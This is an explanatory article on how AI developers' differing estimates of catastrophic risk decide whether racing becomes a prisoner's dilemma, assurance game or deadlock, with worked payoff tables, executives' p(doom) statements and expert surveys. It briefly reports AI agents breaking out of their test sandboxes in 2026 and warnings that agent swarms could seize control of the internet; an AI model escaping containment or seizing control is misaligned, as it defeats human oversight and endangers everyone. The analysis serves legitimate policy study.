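# Disagreement about catastrophic risk among AI developers and its effect on cooperation

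## Why does the estimated risk decide whether AI developers can cooperate?

The companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, meaning a disaster for everyone, including the developers. Human extinction is the most extreme example, and a permanent loss of human control over AI systems is another. If its rivals slow down, a company has much more reason to do the same when it expects a catastrophe than when it doesn't. Its estimate of the risk therefore strongly influences which agreements it would sign and which it would keep. Researchers usually analyze this with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

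A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the current limit of capability. In the United States, the main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Chinese companies, including Alibaba, are some months behind.

Cooperation between such companies could take several forms. The most ambitious is slowing development, which the four biggest laboratories endorsed within nine hours on 12 September 2026 (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Adopting shared minimum safeguards is less demanding. One example is the set of voluntary safety commitments that the five American developers above and the chip maker Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). Developers can also stage their releases, giving a new model to a few testers first and to the public only after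 it has passed certain checks. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote while all three worked at OpenAI, defines cooperation more generally as keeping up an acceptable level of investment in responsible development. This includes testing systems while building them and being willing to delay a release or abandon a project, but it leaves companies free to compete in everything else.

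All of this takes time, and the companies are competing on time. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier companies, describes each company as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Any of them could in theory slow down at any moment, as Huamani and Chan (2026) observe in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, but the companies' proposals depend on mutual collaboration and some government regulation. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement is very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, start from that exchange and ask why coordination should be hard if everyone wants it. The answer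 depends on how each company ranks the possible outcomes, and that ranking changes with the risk.

### Three games

In a two-player game, each developer chooses between racing (building as fast as possible) and restraint (holding back for safety). Game theorists use standard letters for the four possible payoffs. If both developers show restraint, each gets R (reward), and if both race, each gets P (punishment). If only one races, that developer gets T (temptation) and the other gets S (the "sucker's payoff").

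In a prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs rank T > R > P > S. A developer does better by racing whether its rival holds back (T instead of R) or races (P instead of S). Both developers therefore race and each gets P, although both would have preferred R, the payoff when both hold back.

If T and R swap places, the ranking becomes R > T > P > S and the game is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt. Each developer now does best by matching the other's choice, whether that is restraint or racing. Joint restraint and joint racing are therefore both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither developer gains by changing its choice alone. Both prefer joint restraint, and each will choose it if sufficiently sure that the other will too.

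In Deadlock, the payoffs are ordered T > P > R > S. A player prefers a joint race to joint restraint, so there is nothing to negotiate. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a Deadlock as its core game, with payoffs per round of T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6.

In practice, the games differ in what an agreement would need. In an assurance game, a promise of restraint is self-enforcing because neither side gains by breaking it as long as the other keeps it, but the parties lack confidence that the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, the promise must be backed by something like penalties or the threat of later retaliation, and in deadlock neither side wants an agreement.

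### From a probability to a game

A post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, has a model simple enough to do by hand. Let joint restraint pay 0, since nothing happens. Winning the race with a safe system pays W, losing it to a rival's safe system pays L, and disaster pays D, a large negative number that falls on both players. Whoever wins, the winning system causes a disaster with probability p, the catastrophe probability. A developer that races alone is certain to win; if both race, each wins half the time. The four payoffs are then:

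- R = 0
- T = (1 − p)W + pD
- P = (1 − p)(W + L)/2 + pD
- S = (1 − p)L + pD

If the rival races, a developer's best reply is also to race, because P is greater than S for any p below 1, as long as winning is better than losing. Once the rival is racing, the danger exists whatever the developer does, so the term pD appears in both payoffs, and holding back only gives up the developer's chance of winning.

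That leaves two questions. Is restraint the best reply to restraint? It is if T is below 0, that is, if p|D| is greater than (1 − p)W, which rearranges to

p > W / (W + |D|).

And do the players prefer a joint race to joint restraint? They do if P is above 0, or

(1 − p)(W + L)/2 + pD > 0.

Suppose winning is worth W = 1, losing L = −0.5 and disaster D = −9. The threshold for restraint is then 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. For the joint race, the average of winning and losing is 0.25, so the threshold is 0.25/9.25, or about 2.7%. The developers' game changes type at these two values of the risk p. It is an assurance game above 10%, a prisoner's dilemma between 2.7% and 10%, and deadlock below 2.7%.

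| Catastrophe probability | T (race alone) | R (joint restraint) | P (joint race) | S (hold back alone) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −1.00 | 0 | −1.60 | −2.20 | Assurance game |
| 5% | 0.50 | 0 | −0.21 | −0.93 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0 | 0.16 | −0.59 | Deadlock |

At an estimated risk of 20%, a developer racing alone has an 80% chance of gaining 1 and a 20% chance of losing 9, for an expected payoff of 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, so it does better not to race. At 5%, the expected payoff is 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5, so racing alone is better than not racing, even though two developers who both race end up below zero. Only the estimated risk differs between the rows, while the companies' characters and the technology stay the same.

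An estimate above 10% turns the race into an assurance game, in which cooperation is possible but not guaranteed, because both developers racing is still a stable outcome. In Askell and colleagues' account, a developer should weigh each outcome by its confidence that the other side will cooperate, and cooperate if that gives the higher expected payoff. With the payoffs at p = 20%, it should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above 37.5%. The confidence required falls as the estimate rises, from about 77% at p = 12% to about 9% at p = 50%.

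### How bad is disaster, and how good is winning?

The 10% threshold depends entirely on the ratio of D to W, which people dispute. The LessWrong post is a reply to Hunter Ash, who had written that deterrence cannot work for AI unless one's probability of doom is "well north of 50%", because a side that holds back while the other succeeds has lost for good. In the model, 50% is the right threshold only for someone who thinks disaster is exactly as bad as winning is good. If disaster is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%.

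L, the payoff from losing, does not appear in that formula, so the fear of losing cannot by itself turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, however bad losing would be. This is the post's best point against Ash, who was wrong about the kind of game. But Ash had a case about how hard the game is to play, because developers need more trust in each other to cooperate when losing is worse. If losing is ten times worse in the example (L = −5), the game at p = 20% is still an assurance game, but the confidence a developer needs that the other will cooperate rises from 37.5% to about 71%.

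L also determines whether deadlock can occur. The post assumes that losing is as bad as winning is good, so a joint race is worth nothing on average even when it is perfectly safe, and deadlock cannot occur. Deadlock occurs in the example above because a loser suffers only half as much as a winner gains. This assumption seems more natural for companies, since the losers may still share in the benefits of a safe technology, though the figure of one half is only an illustration.

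The opposing objection is that W may be enormous. A commenter on the post pointed out that winning could mean shaping the whole future according to one's own values, and that fast progress could let an individual leader live more or less indefinitely instead of dying of old age. If winning is nine times as good as disaster is bad, the threshold for restraint rises to 90%. No survey or experiment establishes this ratio, so two leaders with the same p can still be in different games. Below, the ratio stays at nine to isolate the effect of p.

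The model also assumes that only the winner's system can do harm. If each racer's system instead has an independent 20% chance of causing disaster, the chance of disaster in a joint race is 36%, and the payoff P falls to −3.08, well below the −2.20 for holding back alone. Restraint is then the better choice whatever the rival does. The post's author accepts this in the comments and calls the result a Harmony game. This result would favor cooperation, but it holds only if a second dangerous system adds substantially to the risk from the first.

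### Where other models put the line

Much of this literature shares a framing from Askell and colleagues, who argued that responsible AI development can be a collective action problem in which all companies would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes it is in its interest not to. In their definition, that belief can depend on what a company expects the others to do, so the definition covers both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game in which trust has failed. Besides trust, they list four conditions that help companies cooperate, one for each payoff: a large gain from mutual cooperation, a small loss from being let down, a small gain from letting others down, and a large shared loss if nobody cooperates. A higher estimated risk of catastrophe mainly reduces the gain from letting others down and increases the shared loss. The paper gives no threshold of catastrophic risk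 above which companies would cooperate, because it represents payoffs with letters rather than numbers and also considers harms such as biased algorithms and faulty self-driving cars.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, do derive one. Their model, published by the research organisation RAND, has two countries, each of which chooses a baseline or an accelerated programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can stand in for human thinking at most tasks. The country that gets there first receives A and the other B. A country on the baseline path facing an accelerating rival has a chance x, below one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which stands for misaligned AI, misuse or war. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

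(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a coordination game, with the payoff order of an assurance game, if c is larger. In words, restraint becomes stable once the cost of dangerous development exceeds the first-mover advantage. The advantage that counts is smaller than the phrase suggests, because it is only the extra chance of winning that acceleration buys, multiplied by the gap between the prizes. If A is 10, B is 4 and x is 0.3, the gap is 6 but restraint is stable as soon as c passes 1.2.

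In the RAND model, deadlock would require a negative c, which Abraham and colleagues consider implausible. The model assumes that AGI arrives whatever the countries do, so two countries that both hold back still split the prize, and a joint race only adds a cost. In the LessWrong model, restraint means that nobody builds AGI and nobody gets its benefits. A sceptic who thinks p is tiny will object far more to a permanent halt than to developing AGI carefully, so deadlock is a more serious problem for a moratorium than for shared safeguards.

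Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, hold the probability of catastrophe from racing at 15% and vary the damage instead. This has much the same effect, because each player weighs the probability multiplied by the damage. Take two evenly matched states, a winner-takes-all prize and little doubt that the technology is achievable. Under their formulas, a joint pause is stable once the damage exceeds about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Below that, each state races. Above about 8.9 times, a state would pause even if its rival raced. A state gives up less by pausing in this model than in the simple one because it keeps some chance of winning.

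Real developers watch each other and adjust rather than choosing once, and this matters in the prisoner's dilemma range. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously set their speed while safety research advances at its own steady rate. Disaster becomes possible whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. With one set of numbers from the paper, if the hazard rate is below 0.5 per unit of time, both firms would rather race than pace themselves together, and no stable arrangement keeps them at the speed of safety research. Between 0.5 and 1, pacing and racing are both stable. Above 1, pacing is stable but racing by both firms is not.

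The hazard rate of 0.5 corresponds to the 2.7% threshold in the simple model, because joint racing and joint restraint are worth the same at that rate. The rate of 1 corresponds to the 10% threshold, above which a firm does not benefit from racing ahead even if its rival would take arbitrarily long to notice. Between the two rates, a one-shot game would be a prisoner's dilemma, but the firms can cooperate if each sees quickly, rather than after a long delay, that the other has sped up and can respond by racing. On this reasoning, good monitoring lets developers cooperate at lower estimates of risk than the 10% figure implies, but it does not help below the lower threshold, where the game is a deadlock because joint racing is worth more than joint restraint.

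Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject the prisoner's dilemma for other reasons. In *Against racing to AGI*, they set out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma matrix and then dispute its payoffs. They argue that racing adds to the risks, that its prize may be smaller than people think, and that it makes opponents more likely to race. Each of these corrections makes a developer's game more like an assurance game, even if p stays the same.

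The estimate also affects how much there is to gain from cooperating. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models the effect of a common rule on pace. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, the rule would lower it to 5.8%, a reduction of 69 percentage points. If the chance is 25%, the rule would lower it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 points. Someone who starts from the lower estimate therefore has less to gain from a treaty but the same reasons to worry about its drawbacks.

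### One probability for both sides

Every calculation so far has used a single p for both developers. Abraham and colleagues state that their two countries have the same information and therefore the same perceptions of risk. Roussel and colleagues treat the harm from losing control as an objective quantity. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh let a firm doubt whether its rival is rational, but both firms know the function that determines the hazard.

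Under this assumption, both developers are playing the same game, and each knows which game the other is playing. A developer at p = 20% needs to be 37.5% sure that its rival will hold back. It can reach that confidence by reasoning alone if it knows that the rival faces the same payoffs and would also rather hold back. Without that knowledge, it needs some other basis for confidence.

The single p reflects a more general convention, the common prior, under which all players start from the same probabilities and differ only in what they have since learned. Their estimates can still differ for a time. If one company runs an evaluation (a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do) and keeps an alarming result to itself, its p will be higher than its rival's because it has information the rival lacks. The convention rules out two companies that know all the same things, trust each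 other's honesty, and still estimate the risk at 20% and 1%. Economists have a good reason to exclude this case, since a modeller who can assign beliefs freely can explain almost any behaviour. But a rule meant to constrain modellers is not much of a guide to how executives form their opinions.

Frontier developers seem to estimate the risk differently. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cites figures of 10% or more from Amodei and Musk and "not zero" from Sam Altman of OpenAI, but applies one threshold to all of them. Abraham and colleagues list differing perceptions among the limitations of their model and note that these would change both the payoffs and the choices. Roussel and colleagues leave them to future work. Askell and colleagues had already outlined in 2019 how such differences could hinder cooperation. If the less cautious companies see little danger, they see little cost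 in failing to reciprocate, and the cautious companies, expecting this, have less reason to cooperate first.

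## How far apart are the developers' estimates, and what do they measure?

Journalists usually ask AI executives for their "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The answers range from nearly zero to one in four, and several executives decline to give a number.

The best-known estimate is from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who said at a conference in Washington in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" and a 75% chance of them going "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI*. These add up to 100%, leaving no probability for outcomes in between, so he was probably speaking loosely. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) gives Amodei's estimate as 10% to 25%. Both articles report that Elon Musk of xAI has put his estimate at about 20%, but neither explains what he would count as doom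 or what period the estimate covers.

On 30 July 2026, a reporter asked Sam Altman of OpenAI for the percentage chance that AI wipes out humanity. Altman called the odds "very low" but wouldn't give a number or a range, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026). In October he told *Vanity Fair* that the chance of AI ending civilisation was "non-zero", as 赵 reported in Chinese in *Altman深度访谈*. An estimate of 1% would fit both answers.

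Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told the podcaster Lex Fridman in July 2025 that the risk was non-zero and probably non-negligible, and he gave no figure either. His colleague Lila Ibrahim, the company's chief AI readiness officer, said "It's not zero" and that anything beyond that would be guessing, in an interview with Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out...*

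Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now head of AMI Labs, is at the other end. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The headline's "zero concerns" referred to a run of incidents in which AI agents had broken out of their test environments, not to extinction. Hong (2026) reports in *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'* that Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which supplies the developers' chips, sees a "0% chance" that 2030 will be the end of the world.

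Mark Zuckerberg of Meta doesn't appear to have given any estimate. His statements are mostly about who will control the technology. In July 2026 he called it "literally impossible" for a single benevolent superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) to be aligned with everyone at once (Knapp, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg Is 'Skeptical' of Silicon Valley Approach to AI*). In an essay published in August, he argued for sharing superintelligence as widely as possible (summarised in CBS News, *5 takeaways from Zuckerberg's essay on his vision for superintelligence*).

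The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot don't appear to have given public estimates either. Martindale (2026) reports in *AI leaders clash over safety fears* that Chinese authorities dismissed the American warnings of September 2026 as fearmongering, but a government's public position is weak evidence of what a company's head believes.

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Ibrahim signed it, but LeCun and Zuckerberg did not. The statement gives no probability, so someone who put the risk at 1% and someone who put it at 25% could both sign it.

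### What counts as doom, and by when?

Few of these answers specify both an event and a time span. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, specified both in a September 2026 post on X. He wrote that AI could kill all humans and that "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (quoted in Shendruk, 2026, *Stop trusting the extinction math*).

| Person | Date | Answer | Event | Time span | Source |
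|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | Axios |
| Elon Musk, xAI | By September 2025 | About 20% | "p(doom)", undefined | None given | Scribner |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | July 2025 | Above zero, no figure | "p(doom)", undefined | None given | Lex Fridman's podcast |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | July 2026 | "Very low", no figure | AI wipes out humanity | None given | TMZ |
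| Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind | August 2026 | "Not zero" | Human extinction | None given | Royle |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Shendruk |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | September 2026 | 0% | The end of the world | By 2030 | Hong |
| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | October 2026 | Not worried "at all" | AI wipes out humanity | None given | Forlini |

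Scribner notes that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. Amodei's phrase could cover all of these outcomes, but Hubinger's covers only extinction, so Amodei's 25% and Hubinger's "over 10%" may reflect the same view of the future.

Different estimates may even lead to the same decision. In the simple model above, with winning worth 1 and disaster −9, the threshold for restraint is 10%. If the event is broader and, on average, a third as bad (D = −3), the threshold rises to 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. A developer that sees a 25% chance of the milder event is in the same position as one that sees a 10% chance of the worse one, at the boundary between a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game.

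The estimates are also hard to compare because they cover different time spans. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20% within three decades, according to Royle. Hubinger's 10% covers only one decade. If the risk were the same every year, his figure would mean about 1% a year and 27% over thirty years, which is more than Hinton's upper estimate. (A constant rate is only a way of comparing the two, since the danger would probably be concentrated around the arrival of much stronger systems.) Shendruk, who is criticising the use of such numbers, changes the date herself a few lines after quoting Hubinger, from "within the next decade" to "by 2030". This puts the same 10% into about four years and more than doubles the annual risk. Huang's 0% is for the period to 2030, so it is compatible with expecting a catastrophe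 in 2033.

The estimates also differ in what they assume other people will do. In the simple model, p is the chance of disaster once somebody has built the system. A figure given in an interview is usually the overall chance, which includes the speaker's guess about whether companies and governments will act in time. Suppose an executive thinks that a race would carry a 45% risk and a careful, coordinated effort a 5% risk, and that the two are equally likely. Asked for one number, she would say 25%, but the relevant risk when deciding whether to join a race is 45%. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, seems to have had this distinction in mind in 2025 when he said he was "optimistic on the p(doom) scenarios" although "the underlying risk is actually pretty high", according to Axios.

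Other warnings are explicitly conditional. In September 2026 Amodei said that, without more work on safeguards, AI agents acting as a swarm could become capable of seizing control of the internet within six to twelve months (Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*). Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI who joined its board that month, wrote that he expects a permanent loss of control if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", and that most people could then die. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quotes him alongside people who give overall odds. But someone who accepts Christiano's warning could still put the overall risk at 2% if they were confident that better alignment will come first.

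### The beliefs behind the number

Even a well-defined probability combines several opinions, and two executives can differ on any of them.

Estimates of extinction risk don't show which other outcomes developers consider disasters, or how severe they think those outcomes would be. In the *Vanity Fair* interview, Altman said that extreme concentration of power in a few companies or countries would also be catastrophic. Zuckerberg's statements suggest that he worries about this more than about extinction. A leader who fears a rival's monopoly as much as a rogue AI has a reason to keep racing that these estimates don't capture.

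Leaders also disagree about what it costs to make a system safe. Zuckerberg (2026), in a post on X, argues that safety largely pays for itself because people won't use agents that don't do what they ask, companies are liable for harm, and any lab that neglects alignment will fall behind. LeCun blames the incidents of 2026 on "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the isolated environments in which companies test agents, and calls such failures "totally preventable". In Seoul in October, he added that developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jet aircraft (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). His low estimate of the risk therefore partly assumes that engineers will do the safety work. Hubinger, by contrast, says that Anthropic still has no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control. If no one knows how to do this, the cost can't be estimated.

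The speed of progress matters because it limits the time available to fix problems. Amodei's warning about the internet covered the following six to twelve months. Altman told Axios in September 2026 that models are developing faster than people can anticipate. LeCun argued in Seoul that AI improves gradually, field by field, and that a system with superhuman powers therefore cannot suddenly appear and rule humanity. He may be right that improvement is gradual, but gradual improvement can still be fast, so he may be wrong to take comfort from it.

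The last of these beliefs concerns whether one's own system is safer than a rival's. Executives rarely express this in terms of catastrophe, though they come close. Zuckerberg writes that Meta delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without first calling on everyone else to do so. LeCun says that many AI labs lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. No leader in the table gives separate probabilities for their own company and for the others, and a single overall figure can hide a large difference between them. In a race between two evenly matched developers, an estimate of 17.5% could be the average of 5% for one's own system and 30% for the rival's.

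So the statements are about different things. Amodei's 25% is an overall probability, while his warning about the internet is mainly about speed. In the answers above, Musk, Hassabis and Ibrahim discuss only the overall probability, and Altman also discusses severity and speed. LeCun discusses the probability, the cost of safety and the speed, and Zuckerberg discusses almost everything except the probability.

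### The spread when everyone answers the same question

Surveys remove some of these differences, because everyone who answers a given question sees the same wording. The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI covered 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Their median answer was a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. A separate group was asked how likely this is to happen because people cannot control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10%. This narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one, so a change of wording was enough to double the median.

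People who work on these risks give higher numbers. Before a summit on existential risk in February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in the field estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. Half the answers fell between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Most people who choose this work already think the danger is large, so the median is weak evidence of what experts in general believe. The wording also left room for interpretation. One respondent put extinction below 10% and attributed most of the risk to disempowerment. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

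In a more recent survey, MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts how likely catastrophic harm was between 2025 and 2030 if companies carry on as they are. In the results, which Scribner reproduces, the experts put the chance at 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 12.8% for false information. The first figure is close to Amodei's 25%, but it covers a much shorter period and presumably includes many events far less severe than the end of humanity.

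Better definitions would not close the gap between estimates. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and concerned participants put it at 25%, a 250-fold difference. In another study it cites, the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record of predicting events) put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. With the simple model's payoffs, 25% is well within the range that produces an assurance game, while 0.1% and 0.38% both produce deadlock.

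Opinions differ within companies too. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it is "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control over unconstrained recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems, or over a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people (Giella 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). Two months earlier, Zuckerberg had been more optimistic, arguing that customers and lawsuits give labs strong reasons to get alignment right. OpenAI's chief executive calls the odds of extinction "very low", while one of its board members expects a permanent loss of control unless alignment improves. A two-player model gives each company a single estimate, p, but a real company's behaviour depends on whose estimate counts when it decides to train or release a system.

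Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning who now works at the French research institute Inria, thinks the companies' staff are unrepresentative. He told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that researchers in general don't share the fear of extinction, but that young people at the AI companies are surrounded by talk of it. Social influence could plausibly raise estimates, but it could just as plausibly lower them among people whose colleagues regard the subject as science fiction. Staff at the companies also see new models before anyone else. The 2023 survey counts against Jordan's claim about researchers in general, since the median estimate among published researchers was 5%, which is far from negligible.

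### Are the numbers only guesses?

Scribner reports that Hinton, who gives a figure himself, told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Shendruk objects that a percentage sounds scientific and lends authority to a claim with no data behind it. Axios explains that inside a lab "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while the public hears it as it would hear a one-in-ten chance of a plane crash.

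Lohn proposes a way to address this complaint. Writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, he argues that probability describes randomness well but ignorance poorly, and that ignorance dominates here. In his example, you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Going by those three sides, you might put the probability of a star at 1/3. But you have seen a star on only one of the six sides, so your *Belief* in a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have stars, because you know only that two do not, so the *Plausibility* of a star is 4/6. The gap between the two figures measures what you don't know.

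Lohn proposes that experts assessing AI risk divide their confidence into three parts that sum to one: certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I). Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I. He calculates the probability as C/(C + N), which leaves out ignorance. An estimate of 25% can therefore come from someone who claims to know everything relevant (C = 0.25, N = 0.75, I = 0) or from someone who knows almost nothing (C = 0.001, N = 0.003, I = 0.996). Plausibility is 25% for the first person and 99.7% for the second.

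The difference matters when an analyst combines opinions. Lohn gives the example of two independent experts who are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. If the rest of their confidence is ignorance, neither has any evidence against a catastrophe, and the combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, each expert mainly has evidence of safety, and one standard rule combines their opinions into about 4%.

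Lohn also shows that the 250-fold gap could exist without any disagreement about the evidence *for* a catastrophe. If both groups have a Belief of 0.0005, but the sceptics are half ignorant and the concerned are 99.8% ignorant, the formula gives 0.1% and 25%. But this result depends heavily on the formula. Splitting each group's ignorance evenly between the two outcomes is equally natural, and gives about 25% for the sceptics and 50% for the concerned, a twofold gap. Lohn also does not think the real groups had the same Belief, since they found different arguments persuasive. He acknowledges that the methods for combining opinions can give strange and varied results, and that his categories, too, are "attempts to quantify the unknowable". He wants policymakers to keep asking for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is on each side.

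These are good questions to put to an executive who says "not zero", but a developer still needs an estimate, because it has to decide whether to train its next model, and that decision implies one. With the payoffs used above, a developer that would race even if its rival held back is acting as though p were below 10%, even if nobody there has named a figure. The inference depends on the rival holding back. If the rival is racing, then racing is the better choice in the same model at any p below 1, so the fact that a company is building AI reveals very little about its estimate.

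Two developers that agree completely about what is known and what isn't can still make different decisions. The half-ignorant sceptic in Lohn's example has a Belief of 0.05% and a Plausibility of about 50%. If these are the lowest and highest reasonable values of p, racing alone is worth about +1 at the bottom of the range and −4 at the top, with the 10% threshold in between. A developer that wants positive evidence of danger before it slows down will therefore race, while one that plans for the worst plausible case will hold back.

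## What happens when one developer is worried and the other is not?

Two developers with different estimates of the risk put different values on the same outcomes. Suppose each applies its own p to the payoffs of the simple model, and each knows the other's figure but thinks it is wrong. (Real companies may not know what their rivals believe, which makes cooperation even harder.) Winning is still worth 1, losing −0.5 and disaster −9, so the thresholds remain 10% and 2.7%. The table compares how a worried developer (p = 20%) and two possible rivals (p = 5% and p = 1%) value the four outcomes.

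| Outcome | Worried developer (20%) | Sceptical rival (5%) | Sceptical rival (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the worried developer races | −1.00 | −0.93 | −0.59 |
| Only the rival races | −2.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Both race | −1.60 | −0.21 | 0.16 |

If both developers are at 20%, joint restraint and a joint race are both stable, and the outcome depends on trust.

Trust no longer helps when the rival puts the risk of catastrophe at 5%, because the rival does better by racing whether the worried developer holds back (0.50 instead of 0) or races (−0.21 instead of −0.93). The worried developer knows the rival's estimate, so it can predict that the rival will race. It races too, because racing gives it −1.60 and holding back alone gives it −2.20. The joint race is the only equilibrium, although both developers would prefer joint restraint.

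Outside enforcement would therefore help both developers, so both should want it. A penalty that lowers the rival's payoff from racing by more than 0.50 removes its gain from racing alone, which makes joint restraint stable. If the penalty lowers each developer's payoff from racing by more than about 0.71, neither will race even if the other does, so the joint race is no longer an equilibrium.

Quick detection could replace a formal penalty here too. The worried developer can credibly threaten to race if its rival does, because racing would then be its best response, and a rival that puts the risk at 5% wants to avoid a joint race. The threat is weaker if the rival can hide its progress. When Fudenberg and Koh let firms keep new capabilities private until they deploy them, a longer delay makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone responds.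 Both firms in their model face the same hazard, but a worried developer watching a sceptical one would have the same problem.

A rival that puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% prefers a joint race to joint restraint, by 0.16. It would therefore turn down a treaty even if enforcement were perfect and free, and a threat to race in reply would not deter it. A government could still impose restraint with a penalty worth more than 0.90 to the rival, but this would be against the rival's wishes. If the rival put the risk at 5%, both companies would want the restraint that the government imposed.

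In both mismatched pairs, the worried developer races at an expected loss of 1.60, which is rational because it would lose more by holding back. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds the same behaviour when there are many firms. Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them.

### The threshold matters more than the gap

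Whether restraint can be stable without enforcement depends on whether both developers' risk estimates are above 10%, not on how far apart they are. Developers at 60% and 12% would disagree widely about AI, but each would hold back if it were sure the other would. Developers at 11% and 9% nearly agree, but joint restraint is unstable because the one at 9% gains 0.1 by racing alone.

Persuasion therefore changes the outcome only when it moves a developer across a threshold. Without enforcement, raising a sceptic's p from 3% to 9% changes nothing, but raising it from 9% to 11% makes restraint possible. At the lower threshold, a move from 2% to 3% turns an opponent of an enforced treaty into a supporter. Developers near a threshold could easily be wrong about which game they are in, because nobody knows their own p to within a percentage point and the thresholds rest on disputed payoffs.

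The further the sceptic's risk estimate is below the threshold, the larger the penalty needed to make restraint stable. A penalty worth just over 0.1 is enough when the two developers put the risk at 11% and 9%, compared with 0.5 when the sceptic puts it at 5%.

A large gap can also help with trust, because a developer only just above the threshold is safer with a very worried rival than with one that shares its views. If two developers both put the risk at 12%, each must be about 77% sure of the other's restraint to hold back itself. If one of them puts the risk at 60% instead, it needs to be only about 6% sure. The developer at 12% can see this, so it has good reason to expect the other to hold back.

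### Could the worried developer pay the sceptic?

By its own estimate, the developer that puts the risk at 1% loses only 0.16 by moving from a joint race to joint restraint, while the developer that puts it at 20% gains 1.6. Both would expect to gain from restraint if the more worried developer paid the other any amount between 0.16 and 1.6. If a contract could bind them both, some payment would work whenever the average of their two risk estimates was above 2.7%, so one very worried developer could make up for one very sceptical one.

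However, the sceptic has to keep its word. Once its rival holds back, it could take the payment and race alone, which it values at 0.90. If losing the payment is the only penalty for racing, the payment has to exceed 0.90 rather than 0.16. The developer at 20% would still gain from the deal, but one below about 12% would not.

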